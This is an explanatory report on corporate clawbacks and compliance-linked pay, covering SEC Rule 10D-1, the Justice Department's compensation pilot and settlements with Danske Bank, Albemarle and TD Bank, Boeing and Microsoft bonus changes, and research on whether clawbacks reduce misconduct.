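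Suppose a chief executive received a $1 million bonus based on profits and would have received $700,000 under the corrected accounts. Rule 10D-1 requires the company to recover the extra $300,000, without a reduction for the tax he paid. If misconduct caused the error, the SEC could seek the whole $1 million under section 304, plus his profits from selling the company's shares that year.

Neither rule would apply to the sales manager. If her company had disguised the bribe as a consulting fee and later had to correct its accounts, the chief executive might lose pay while she kept hers. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ's Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* described the pilot as broader than section 304 because it covered private companies and employees at several levels.

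Weinstein and Wells preferred Rule 10D-1 to the pilot in one respect, because it excuses a company from recovering pay when recovery would break the law or cost more than the amount to be recovered. But the rule needs these exceptions because it is mandatory. Under the pilot, a company that thought a clawback too expensive could give up the credit.

### SEC changes in 2025 and 2026

Both rules remained in force in early December 2026, though Rule 10D-1 has faced criticism. *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful*, an April 2025 article, argued that Congress had authorized a much narrower rule. In June 2025, clawback requirements were among the subjects for possible reconsideration at an SEC meeting on executive pay, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026).

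On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed to cut back what companies must disclose about executive pay. The proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules it would amend, so companies would still have to recover excess pay, but it includes a provision on how they disclose those recoveries. Gayed (2026) reported in an investor newsletter, *The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet*, that the proposal would also remove the clawback checkboxes from the cover of the annual report.

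Most companies would have to disclose the pay of only two executives, down from at least five under the current rules. Rule 10D-1 would still apply to other executives, but investors would find it harder to see how much of those executives' pay was at risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), if the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, companies with calendar fiscal years would first have to follow it in their 2029 proxy statements, the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings.

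The SEC may also be less willing to use section 304 against executives who did nothing wrong. Jones Day (2026) found that the agency had moved away from cases based on negligence or strict liability, which requires no fault, and toward intentional misconduct. However, the law firm McGuireWoods reported that the SEC's enforcement division had received approval for a new group to investigate violations of auditing standards and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The group could bring section 304 cases, but its creation does not show that the SEC will pursue executives who were not personally at fault.

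## Putting compliance criteria into bonuses and promotions

Compliance criteria let lawful conduct affect everyone's pay every year, whereas clawbacks and withholding take pay away after misconduct. Under the pilot, every company that settled with the Criminal Division had to adopt some compliance criteria and report on them annually. It is unconfirmed whether agreements signed since March 2026 still require this.

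### Danske Bank's rule for executives

The Division tried the idea three months before the pilot, when Danske Bank pleaded guilty in December 2022. Danske's branch in Estonia had served customers from Russia and elsewhere without proper checks, and about $160 billion of their transactions passed through accounts at US banks. Danske had lied to those banks about the branch's controls. It agreed to forfeit more than $2 billion.

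Under its plea agreement with the Justice Department, Danske must evaluate each executive on what they have done to keep their part of the bank within the law and the bank's own compliance rules. An executive with a failing score receives no bonus for that year. Where the law allows, the bank must also be able to penalize executives if it later finds that their conduct after the plea contributed to a compliance failure.

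This rule fits what went wrong at Danske, where executives knew about the problem. In 2014 they discussed a highly critical draft report from the Estonian regulator. One said that if even half of it was correct, the bank should be moving "much faster" to shut down its non-resident business. The bank closed that business in January 2016. Under the new rule, an executive could lose a bonus for responding so slowly, even if he had broken no rule himself.

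According to the Estonian regulator, Danske branch employees had shown customers how to avoid checks on their transactions. The agreement requires the bank to discipline such employees, but only executives automatically lose their bonuses for a failing score. The agreement lets the bank decide what counts as failing.

Danske had to give prosecutors a work plan within 60 days and a report within a year, followed by two more annual reports. Each review had to test the compliance program as well as describe it. Bank representatives also had to meet prosecutors at least quarterly. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how many executives failed the compliance criteria or lost a bonus.

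The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *Danske Bank Plea Demonstrates Continuing Government Focus on Executive Accountability* (2023) identified the settlement as the first to link executive pay to compliance since Monaco's September 2022 memorandum. The firm could not tell whether the clause reflected the size of Danske's crimes or a general change in policy. The pilot, announced a few weeks later, showed that the policy had changed.

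### The three kinds of criteria and the clauses companies signed

The Department of Justice's pilot memorandum gives three examples of compliance criteria:

- a ban on bonuses for employees who do not meet compliance requirements
- disciplinary measures for employees who break the law and for culpable supervisors
- rewards for employees who show full commitment to compliance

A company did not have to adopt all three. Prosecutors could adapt the requirement to the case, and they had to take account of the company's existing pay system and of US and foreign law. As a result, companies made very different promises:

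| | Danske Bank, December 2022 | Albemarle, September 2023 | TD Bank, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose pay | Executives | Directors, officers and employees, plus outside agents where appropriate | Directors, officers and employees |
| Ban on bonuses | Yes, after a failing score | Not specified | Yes, for anyone who does not meet compliance requirements |
| Penalties for past conduct | For conduct after the plea | Not specified in the pay clause | Terms that let the bank seek to recover pay from wrongdoers and culpable supervisors |
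| Rewards | Measures to encourage compliance | Mechanisms to encourage compliance | Bonus criteria for employees who show full commitment |

The Justice Department's agreement with Albemarle is the loosest of the three. The company must include "criteria related to compliance" in its pay and bonus system, subject to local labor laws, but it can choose the criteria. It could comply by making 5 percent of a bonus depend on an annual ethics review.

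The strictest terms are in the Justice Department's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024), which makes all three of the memorandum's examples minimum requirements. The bank's parent companies must apply the same incentives to their own staff who work on matters the compliance program covers. Without that provision, an executive in Toronto who oversaw the US bank's controls could have kept a bonus that a colleague in New Jersey lost.

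Even TD's clause does not define the "compliance performance requirements" that employees must meet, so it leaves the most important choice to the bank. If the only requirement is an online course, almost nobody will lose a bonus. An independent monitor, who is assessing for three years whether TD is keeping its compliance commitments, can challenge a weak definition.

TD also has strong reasons to take the clause seriously. Thirty days before the agreement ends, the holders of six senior posts, including the chief executives of the US bank and of the whole group, must certify that the bank has met its compliance obligations. If prosecutors decide that it has not, they can charge it with any federal crime they know about, including the one it settled. Prosecutors must give the bank 30 days to respond before charging it, but they alone make the decision.

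### The sixteen companies

The U.S. Department of Justice's midterm report lists the companies that had agreed to compliance criteria by November 2024. It gives their number as sixteen, but the list has fifteen entries. The total is sixteen only if TD Bank and its US parent company, which share an entry, are counted separately. The list also includes the crypto exchange Binance, the defense contractor Raytheon, the commodity traders Gunvor and Trafigura, and two British insurance brokers.

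The midterm report's summary says the sixteen companies had "implemented" the criteria, but the body says they had entered into agreements requiring them. The second description is safer, because TD Bank had pleaded guilty only the month before, and a company can rarely rewrite its bonus plan, apply it and pay people under it in a few weeks. Sixteen is the number of companies that promised to adopt the criteria, and the Division has not published how many employees have gained or lost pay as a result.

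The report describes several practices without naming the companies:

- One company under an agreement made its annual reviews consider whether employees had followed compliance standards and reported misconduct.
- Another had managers rate both what employees achieved and how they achieved it. The ratings affect pay and promotion.
- A third, which had dropped contract wins from its commercial team's bonuses before it settled, also tied incentive pay to completing ethics training and taking part in an annual integrity review.

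The third company's most important change was probably to stop paying bonuses for contract wins, because a small reward for attending ethics training does little to offset a bonus for a contract won with a bribe. But a sales team with no reward for sales may sell less. A company that wants to keep some reward for sales could pay bonuses on the profit from a contract after two years, or exclude contracts won through agents whom compliance staff have not approved.

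The company that added reporting to its reviews saw more internal reports of possible compliance problems, which the Division presented as a success. The company had also run a publicity campaign for all employees, so the reviews may have contributed little to the increase. More reports can also mean more misconduct, though they usually give a company a better chance of finding it early.

A promotion can matter more than a bonus because it raises pay for years. If a promotion is worth $40,000 a year, delaying it for two years after a violation costs the employee $80,000. Colleagues can also see who gets promoted, whereas bonuses are usually private. A company that promotes a top salesperson soon after confirming that she broke the rules undermines even strict bonus criteria.

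### Four designs for a $100,000 bonus

The sales manager in the earlier example earned a $100,000 bonus for 2024, a year in which she bribed a customer's official. Her company could have built compliance into that bonus in four ways:

- **Pass-fail gate.** She receives nothing if she fails on compliance.
- **Multiplier.** The company multiplies her bonus by a compliance score between 0 and 1.2. Here a serious failure scores 0.5.
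- **Scorecard weight.** Compliance determines 10 percent of the bonus and commercial results determine the rest.
- **Deferral.** The company pays $60,000 in March 2025 and the other $40,000 three years later, unless misconduct comes to light first.

The table shows what the bribe costs her under each design if the company has no right to claw back pay and her commercial results are exactly on target.

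| Design | Company learns in January 2025 | Company learns in June 2026 | Company learns in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail gate | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiplier of 0.5 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 percent weight | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $40,000 deferred | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Gate and deferral together | $100,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

The gate, the multiplier and the scorecard all depend on what the company knows on the day it sets the bonus. Bribery often stays hidden for years, so deferral can cost a wrongdoer more on average than the harsher-looking gate, even though deferral puts less of the bonus at risk.

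Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the company discovers the bribe before it pays the bonus and a 40 percent chance that it discovers it in the following three years. Her average loss is $10,000 under the gate, $5,000 under the multiplier, $1,000 under the scorecard and $20,000 under the deferral. Combining the gate and the deferral raises her average loss to $26,000.

If the bribe added $30,000 to her bonus, none of these designs would make it unprofitable for her. Her average loss would match her gain only if the company combined the gate with a deferral of at least half the bonus. Dismissal and prosecution would add to her loss, but the company should not assume that its bonus plan alone will deter her.

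Another weakness of the scorecard is that strong commercial results can offset a compliance failure. If the bribe lifts her commercial results to 120 percent of target, she receives 90 percent of $120,000, or $108,000, which is more than her target bonus even though she scored zero on compliance. With a 10 percent weight on compliance, this happens whenever her commercial results exceed about 111 percent of target.

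Because failing a gate costs an employee the whole bonus, a manager will hesitate to fail anyone for a moderate lapse, such as approving an agent before compliance staff had finished their checks. An employee who knows she has failed also has no more of that year's bonus to lose. A multiplier lets the company cut the bonus by 10 percent for a moderate lapse and cancel it for a bribe. A sensible plan might use a multiplier for ordinary lapses, a gate for serious violations and a deferral for violations that surface later.

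The choice also depends on what the company has promised. A 10 percent scorecard weight would probably satisfy Albemarle's clause but would breach TD's, because an employee who failed on compliance could still receive up to 90 percent of her bonus.

### How compliance criteria go wrong

The most common sign of an empty criterion is probably that everyone passes. Suppose a company gives all 400 of its managers a passing score in a year when its investigators confirmed violations in 12 of their teams. Some of those 12 managers may have supervised carefully and been deceived, but it would be surprising if all of them had. The company could find the problem in an afternoon by comparing the scores with its log of confirmed cases. Requiring a fixed share of managers to fail would be a poor remedy, because in a good year it would penalize people who had done nothing wrong.

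Companies are also tempted to measure whatever is easy to count, such as training completion, which their systems already record and where nearly everyone reaches 100 percent. But a sales manager who pays bribes may well have finished her anti-bribery course on time. It is more useful to measure what employees retain from training and how well the training works, as Albemarle's agreement requires.

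Counting individual tasks, such as completed courses, can also miss executives' spending decisions, as TD Bank's crimes show. According to its plea agreement, the bank kept to a "flat cost paradigm" and did not substantially update its transaction monitoring between 2014 and 2022, despite repeated warnings. Every branch employee could have completed every course during those years without changing how much the bank spent on monitoring. A useful criterion for the executives would have been whether they funded the controls that the bank's own staff said it needed.

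A criterion that penalizes managers for reported incidents can do harm by giving them a reason to discourage reports. Suppose each confirmed incident takes $5,000 off a regional manager's bonus. One manager encourages her staff to speak up, and the company confirms 12 incidents in her region, while another discourages reports and has only two confirmed. The first manager loses $60,000 and the second loses $10,000, so the first has a strong reason to discourage reports the next year.

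To see whether this is happening, a company can compare internal reports with evidence that managers do not control, such as customer complaints, audit findings and anonymous surveys. If reports fall by half while customer complaints stay level, staff have probably stopped reporting some problems. The company could instead reduce managers' bonuses only for incidents that auditors or customers found first, and give managers credit for problems their own teams reported and fixed.

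Finally, directors can override the result. They may decide that a failure was outside an executive's control, or offset some of the loss with a special award, such as the $2 million in shares that TD's board gave Leo Salom. Such decisions can be reasonable, so a single one proves little. A company should record both the amount its formula produced and the amount it paid, including special awards. If every adjustment over five years favored the executives, the formula has little effect on their pay.

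### Boeing's changes after the 2024 door plug accident

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing reviewed its bonus plan that month and gave far more weight to operational performance, which includes safety and quality, in its commercial airplanes business. For 2025 it gave operational results even less weight than before the accident:

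| Bonus year | Financial results | Operational results | Who was covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 25% | All three business units |
| 2024 | 40% | 60% | Commercial airplanes |
| 2025 | 80% | 20% | Whole company |

The 2025 weights come from Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026), which describes a single "One Company Score" covering more than 100,000 employees as well as top executives. Boeing used a single score to unite the workforce behind the same priorities, and kept it for 2026. The 20 percent covers both safety and execution, such as meeting commitments to customers, and safety has no separate weight.

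Bonuses have varied widely. For 2024, Boeing (2025) gave its former chief executive, David Calhoun, no annual bonus, and the executives named in its pay disclosures received an average of 14 percent of their targets. Those low payouts are weak evidence that the new safety weighting worked, since Boeing's financial results were also poor. For 2025, the company score was 131 percent of target:

| Measure | Weight | Points earned |
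|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 131 |

If Boeing had scored zero on safety and execution, its total score would still have been 116. An employee with a $100,000 target bonus would have received $116,000 instead of $131,000. The plan has the same weakness as the 10 percent scorecard, because strong cash flow and revenue would have more than made up for a complete failure on safety.

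The company-wide score also gives individuals little reason to act differently. A mechanic who stops work to report a defect has almost no effect on a score shared by more than 100,000 people.

Boeing has a partial answer to both criticisms. Executives' bonuses also depend on an individual score, which can reduce the payout to zero or raise it by up to 20 percent. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that individual scores give more weight to how employees work, judged against values that include safety and quality, than to what they achieve. Because the score multiplies the payout, a manager who neglects safety could lose far more than the scorecard alone would take away. How often that has happened is unconfirmed, and only some employees receive individual scores.

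The safety measures are of mixed quality. Boeing developed some of them with the Federal Aviation Administration, its safety regulator, which makes it harder for managers to choose easy targets. It also counts recordable employee injuries, and in 2025 its rate of 1.54 beat the target of 1.6. An injury rate can fall because workplaces become safer or because people stop reporting injuries. There is no evidence here of underreporting at Boeing, but a company that pays bonuses on this measure should check for it.

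Boeing added a stronger safety condition to its long-term share awards for 2024. These awards pay between 0 and 200 percent of the original grant, depending on cash flow over three years. According to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, part of Boeing's financial disclosures, the company can cut the payout by 25 percent or to zero if it does not complete two product safety goals on time, even if cash flow is good.

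The three-year period ends in December 2026, so the result is not yet known. The safety condition may not matter, because it can only reduce a payout earned under the cash-flow test. Boeing's 2023 awards paid nothing after cash flow missed its target.

For 2025, Boeing replaced these performance awards for top executives with stock options that gain value only if the share price rises more than 20 percent. Boeing's description of the options includes no safety condition. The company returned to performance awards in 2026.

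### Microsoft's security criteria

Microsoft also changed its pay plan after a serious security failure. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for senior US officials, and a federal review board concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. The next month, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that, starting in July 2024, security would determine one-third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

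The one-third weight for security applies only to the part of the bonus based on individual performance. If that part made up 30 percent of an executive's bonus, security would determine 10 percent. An executive with a $100,000 target bonus who scored zero on security would lose $10,000, and good financial results could make up the difference. Long-term share awards, which make up most of a senior Microsoft executive's pay, would be unaffected.

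Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and the board roughly halved it, to about $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mainly because of share awards. The bonus cut came before the one-third rule took effect, and it is unconfirmed how much security scores have changed executives' bonuses since then.

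## Judging whether clawbacks and compliance-linked pay change conduct

Boeing's and Microsoft's figures show how much pay was at risk, but not whether anyone behaved differently because of it. The Criminal Division claimed to have some evidence on this, and the Department of Justice wrote in its November 2024 midterm report that the compensation pilot was "generating positive results" and changing corporate behavior.

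### The Department's own evidence

The Division mainly reported that sixteen companies had agreed to adopt compliance criteria, that one unnamed company had seen more internal reports of possible problems, and that almost every company it encountered had compliance metrics in its pay system or was considering such policies.

The first fact is weak evidence about conduct, because the Division had made the criteria a condition of settling. The third is also weak, because the companies that prosecutors encounter are mostly under investigation and know that prosecutors will ask about pay, and a company can say it is considering a policy without adopting one. The Division gave no figure for how many companies used such metrics before March 2023. Some companies may have changed their pay plans for other reasons, such as the clawback rule that the SEC had adopted five months earlier.

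The increase in internal reports is the only evidence about what employees did. Suppose reports rose from 100 to 150 a year at that company, and from 100 to 140 at similar companies that had not changed their pay plans. The new plan would then explain at most 10 of the 50 extra reports. The Division published no figures for the company or for similar ones, and it did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the increase.

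The Division could have made a better comparison by looking at confirmed violations and repeat offenses among companies that settled with it before and after the pilot began. Most companies that settled in the two years before the pilot made no promise about pay, while every company that settled afterwards did, and both groups report to prosecutors on their compliance programs. With only sixteen companies in the later group, however, the Division could have detected only a large difference.

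### Fewer restatements after companies adopt clawbacks

Researchers know much more about clawbacks for false accounts, because public companies must disclose when they restate their results. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan et al., 2012) covers 2,183 non-financial US companies from 2000 to 2009. By the end of that period, 343 had voluntarily adopted a clawback policy.

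These 343 companies later had to correct 11.9 percent of their annual accounts from before they adopted the policy and 1.3 percent of those from afterwards. To exclude any general improvement in accounting, the researchers subtracted the change at companies without clawbacks over the same years. That left a drop of about 8 percentage points, or 6 points when they compared each adopter with a company of similar size, profitability and governance.

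deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also found fewer misstatements after adoption, and found that investors treated the companies' reported earnings as more informative.

The adopters in the 2012 results had been slightly more likely than other companies to misstate their accounts before adopting clawbacks. This counts against the explanation that honest companies might adopt clawbacks simply to advertise their honesty, in which case the policy would change nothing. But a company that has just had an accounting scandal may replace its finance chief, hire better accountants and adopt a clawback in the same year. Matching it with a similar company does not show which of these changes helped.

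Fewer restatements can also mean that fewer errors come to light. Misstatements took about 15 months on average to discover, so some errors in recent accounts might not yet have been found. Repeating the test without the final year led to the same conclusion. A manager who would lose a bonus after a restatement may also resist making one, and that possibility is harder to dismiss. Auditors charged firms that adopted clawbacks less and finished their reports sooner, which could mean that the accounts were better or that the auditors were checking less carefully.

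### Manipulation that the clawback does not reach

A manager who wants to report a higher profit has two main methods. She can change an accounting estimate, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Or she can change the business itself, by cutting research or offering discounts that bring next year's sales forward. Auditors may challenge the estimate and force a restatement, but they rarely object to a smaller research budget, so a clawback triggered by restatements puts her pay at risk only if she uses the first method.

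Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether managers switch from one method of manipulating earnings to another. They matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that had not. After adoption, profit-inflating estimates fell by about 2 percent of a company's assets, but companies also cut spending on research, advertising and administration by about 2.4 percent of assets. Total manipulation did not fall, and may have risen slightly. About 58 percent of the adopters switched from inflating estimates to cutting spending, compared with 30 percent of the other companies.

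The researchers could not observe motives, so they inferred manipulation when a company spent less than a statistical model predicted. Some of those cuts may have been good decisions, but two findings support the researchers' interpretation. The switch was concentrated in fast-growing companies and companies whose investors trade often, where managers are under the most pressure to meet short-term targets. The companies that cut spending also had higher profits and share returns at first, but the gains disappeared within three years.

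Other researchers have found similar side effects. The University of Melbourne's *Incentives and Corporate Decisions* summarizes a 2024 study by Biddle, Chan and Joo, who found that companies cut research and invested less efficiently after adopting clawbacks, especially where executives' pay depended heavily on performance. *Will the SEC ever finalize section 954, the clawbacks rule*, an article for finance executives, describes a study in which managers responded to clawbacks by lowering their companies' tax rates.

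Clawbacks also seem to make managers more cautious. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with clawbacks had less volatile share prices and more conservative investment and financial policies. Shareholders benefited on average, with larger gains at companies with a history of wrongdoing and smaller gains at companies with many growth opportunities or large research budgets.

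But caution about investments is different from obeying the law. The 2019 working paper also linked clawbacks to earlier management of legal and cyberattack risks, which is closer to compliance. The published article's abstract does not mention that result, so the result deserves little weight.

### How rarely companies take pay back

By 2013 about 80 percent of S&P 500 companies had clawback provisions, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Clawback provisions* (2016). Very few used them. For *Where are the Clawbacks?* (2020), Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson collected 6,736 restatements from 2004 to 2019, including 500 that involved alleged misconduct. They could match only 15 to a clawback by the company. The SEC recovered pay in another 24 cases.

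Boards do not seem to have quietly cut pay instead of clawing it back, since the total pay of chief executives and finance chiefs did not change noticeably after restatements with alleged misconduct. Dismissal was a more common response, and companies that dismissed an executive were less likely to pursue a clawback.

Even after 2009, when clawbacks became somewhat more common, companies recovered pay after only 7 percent of the restatements that involved alleged misconduct. An executive who had gained $1 million from false accounts would therefore have lost about $70,000 to clawbacks on average, even after the falsehood came to light, which is far less than losing the job would usually have cost.

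This makes the large drop in restatements harder to attribute to clawbacks. Managers may have overestimated the threat, or the companies' other reforms may have caused most of the drop. Christensen and colleagues pointed out that if managers overestimated the threat, the effect should fade as they learn how seldom boards act.

### Early evidence on the SEC's compulsory rule

Rule 10D-1, which makes listed companies recover excess bonuses after a restatement, gives researchers a better test because companies could not choose whether to adopt it. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that had to adopt a clawback with companies that already had one (Richter, 2025, *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*).

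The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner. Their share prices rose by 1 to 2 percent around the SEC's main announcements, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). The comparison may understate the rule's effect, because companies with weak voluntary policies also had to strengthen them.

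Audit fees rose in this study but fell in the 2012 study, and both teams treated the change as a good sign. Either may be right, since a company can pay more for a more thorough audit or pay less because its accounts are cleaner. But if both a rise and a fall can be read as improvement, audit fees are poor evidence that managers became more honest. Schonberger said it will take years to learn how the rule affects misreporting, because restatements often come long after the error.

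Investors had also welcomed the rule when the SEC proposed it in 2015. *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani, 2025) found that shares in companies without clawbacks rose by an extra 0.6 percent around the announcement. The Weinberg Center's *More Exciting Scholarship from Professor Mahmud* puts the average gain at $38.6 million per company. These figures reflect what investors expected before the rule had changed anyone's pay.

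Recoveries remain uncommon. In the first half of 2025, 50 companies disclosed that they had checked whether they needed to recover pay, and six disclosed a clawback, according to figures cited by the insurance broker Gallagher. Only two companies disclosed clawbacks in the first half of 2024. Macy's, the department store chain, recovered $600,000 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses. The low count does not prove that boards are avoiding the rule, because many accounting corrections do not affect the figures that determine bonuses.

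### Why rewarding one task can weaken another

In a 1991 article, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how a bonus can damage work it does not cover. Suppose a sales manager works 50 hours a week and has no preference about how she spends them. Her company wants her to sell for 40 hours and spend the other 10 checking its foreign agents for signs of bribery. It can count her sales but cannot see how carefully she checks an agent.

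1. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to favor either task and divides her time as the company asks.
2. The company adds a bonus worth $20 for each hour of selling. An hour spent checking agents now costs her $20, so she sells for all 50 hours.
3. The company could offer $20 an hour for checking too, but it can count only completed forms. She can fill in a form in five minutes without checking anything.
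4. To get the checking done, the company has to reduce the sales bonus or give the checks to someone whose pay does not depend on sales.

When important work can't be measured, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus. If the company can measure the work only imprecisely, a bonus for it makes the manager's pay depend partly on luck, and she will want more money to accept that risk. The company may then do best with weak bonuses for both this work and the work that is easier to measure.

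Compliance criteria can cause the same problem. For example, a bonus for finishing training courses may lead employees to spend less time checking agents, as well as less time selling. The pilot required companies to add compliance criteria but not to weaken their sales bonuses. The unnamed company that stopped paying its commercial team for winning contracts came closer to following the theory.

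Clawbacks have a related drawback. *The Costs and Benefits of Clawback Provisions in CEO Compensation* (Chen, Greene and Owers, 2015) presents a model in which a clawback makes executives care about results for longer and reduces misreporting. But it can make the measure of their performance less reliable, which weakens their reason to work hard. An executive who may lose a bonus because of someone else's honest mistake has less control over what she earns.

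### When compulsory deferral backfires

Deferring a bonus gives the company more time to discover misconduct, but it also makes the bonus worth less to the employee, who would rather have the money now. Suppose the sales manager values a $100,000 bonus 10 percent less for each year she waits, and the chance that her company has discovered a bribe rises from 10 percent at the start to 50 percent after three years and 55 percent after seven.

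| Company pays the bonus | Value to her today | Chance the company has discovered the bribe | Average loss from bribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $100,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| After three years | $75,000 | 50% | $38,000 |
| After seven years | $51,000 | 55% | $28,000 |

In these values, the bonus is divided by 1.1 for each year of delay. The first three years of delay greatly increase the deterrent, but the next four weaken it because few additional bribes come to light while the bonus keeps losing value.

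*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, analyzes how employers respond to such requirements. In their model, a bank decides how much to pay a manager for preventing failures, and a regulator then requires it to defer her bonus. If she has good offers elsewhere, the bank must raise her pay to keep her. As long as the increase also depends on her conduct, she has more to lose and becomes more careful.

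If a manager's other offers are poor, the bank doesn't have to raise her pay. Deferral makes it more expensive for the bank to motivate careful work, so the bank may accept less careful work unless the extra delay reveals much more about how she behaved. They concluded that moderate deferral reliably helps only when managers have good alternatives, and that very long deferral always backfires.

An employer can also undermine a deferral or clawback rule by moving pay into salary, which the manager keeps even after misconduct. If the company halves the sales manager's three-year deferred bonus and raises her salary to compensate, her average loss from bribing falls from $38,000 to $19,000.

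The evidence on whether companies adjust pay to offset clawbacks is fairly reassuring. Dambra and his colleagues found no increase in chief executives' pay after Rule 10D-1 and no move away from performance-based pay, although Schonberger had expected one. A study of finance chiefs by Kroos, Schabus and Verbeeten, reported by CPA Practice Advisor (2018), found that companies with clawbacks tied bonuses more closely to accounting results. That exposes more pay to the clawback but also gives the finance chief more reason to improve the figures.

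Shareholders may also find it expensive to protect managers from personal penalties. Stanford CDDRL's *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs* describes a model in which regulators fine managers directly. In that model, shareholders who want the misconduct to continue must offer managers much more stock to make the risk worthwhile.

Banks have used pay deferral and clawbacks more than most companies, but there is little evidence that these tools reduced misconduct at banks. In *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior*, a thesis on 228 financial firms from 2007 to 2012, Zhang found that risk fell after firms adopted clawbacks. The period includes the financial crisis, when risk was unusually high, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. Lower risk also does not show that fewer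 employees broke the law.

### Whether stock pay leads managers to neglect compliance

Bonuses and clawbacks may affect conduct less than the shares executives hold. Armour, Gordon and Min (2018) argued that paying managers in stock leads them to spend too little on compliance, in *Short-Changing Compliance*, a working paper later published as *Taking Compliance Seriously*.

Suppose a compliance program costs $10 million now and removes a 20 percent chance of a $100 million fine in six years. The program saves the company an average of $20 million in fines, so shareholders should want it. A chief executive who owns 1 percent of the shares and plans to sell them in three years bears $100,000 of the cost but will have sold before the fine would be due.

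That would not matter if the share price already reflected the program's value, because she could then sell at the higher price. But companies disclose very little about compliance, so investors cannot value it. Armour and colleagues argued that managers prefer not to disclose more. Companies with the most to fear from misconduct gain the most from compliance spending, so investors could take a large program as a sign that the company is risky. Stock options make the problem worse. They gain value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero, so they give managers less reason to spend on compliance, which mainly prevents large falls in the share price.

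Directors are supposed to correct the chief executive's mistakes, but US public companies now pay directors, like chief executives, mostly in stock. Delaware law, which governs many of these companies, makes directors liable for poor oversight of compliance only if the failure is so complete that it amounts to bad faith. *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer than 5 percent of US public companies had a board compliance committee, though some of the others presumably leave compliance to their audit committees.

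The proposed remedy is a "compliance clawback" for directors. Courts would hold directors liable for less extreme failures, but directors would repay only a proportionate part of their stock pay. If a compliance failure cut the share price by 20 percent, a director who had received $500,000 in stock might repay $100,000. Directors would lose money in proportion to shareholders' losses, and the cap on repayment would keep boards from overspending on compliance out of fear. Shareholders could propose such a rule at individual companies, or judges could develop it.

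Evidence from outside accounting gives the diagnosis some support. *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance* (Bouwmeester and Matthaei, 2026) studied 684 listed US companies and their fines for breaking employment, environmental, safety and other rules. Companies received about 16.5 percent more fines when the share of an executive's pay in equity was 20 percent higher (for example, 48 percent instead of 40 percent). Companies that paid executives higher salaries relative to company size received fewer fines.

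This association does not show that the pay caused the violations. A fast-growing company might pay more in stock and also break more rules. The study included only companies that regulators had fined at least once, and its main measure counted fines regardless of their size. It also attributed subsidiaries' fines to executives at the parent company, who may have known nothing about the violations.

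The remedy also depends on shareholders suffering a visible loss when misconduct comes to light, but Coffee found that corporate fines seldom affect the share price. If the price does not fall, a director would owe nothing, and making executives hold their shares for longer would help little. The proposal fits disasters such as the Wells Fargo scandal better than ordinary bribery settlements, for which a clawback based on what the person did, as in the pilot, is more useful.

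### Applying the accounting results to fraud, bribery and safety

The clawbacks in these studies covered senior executives' pay. The results apply most directly to accounting fraud by those executives and less well to other misconduct.

Auditors examine a company's accounts every year, but nobody routinely looks for a bribe disguised as a consulting fee. An employee who pays bribes is therefore probably less likely to lose pay than one who falsifies accounts, and any loss comes later. The offender may also be a regional salesperson who worries more about this quarter's commission or keeping her job than about a clawback.

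Managers may also find new ways to avoid the penalty. In the accounting studies, they shifted from adjusting estimates to cutting spending. A sales director who could lose pay for knowing about bribes might hire more outside agents and ask fewer questions. The pilot tried to prevent this by covering supervisors who were willfully blind to misconduct, but a company would have to prove that the director had deliberately avoided learning about the bribes.

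Safety failures often begin with many small decisions, such as postponing an inspection or accepting a late repair. Most of these decisions cause no accident, and there may be no single executive at fault. Holmström and Milgrom's theory is a better guide to these failures than the research on restatements, because much of the work that prevents accidents is hard to measure. The theory suggests that reducing bonuses for speed and output would be better than adding a small reward for safety.

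Direct evidence is scarce partly because nobody knows how many bribes go undetected. If prosecutors find fewer bribes after a company changes its pay plan, employees may be paying fewer or hiding them better. *Building Better Compliance*, a legal commentary, argued that compliance policy still depends too much on "aphorisms and hunches" and praised Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin for using federal administrative data as an indirect measure of corporate crime.

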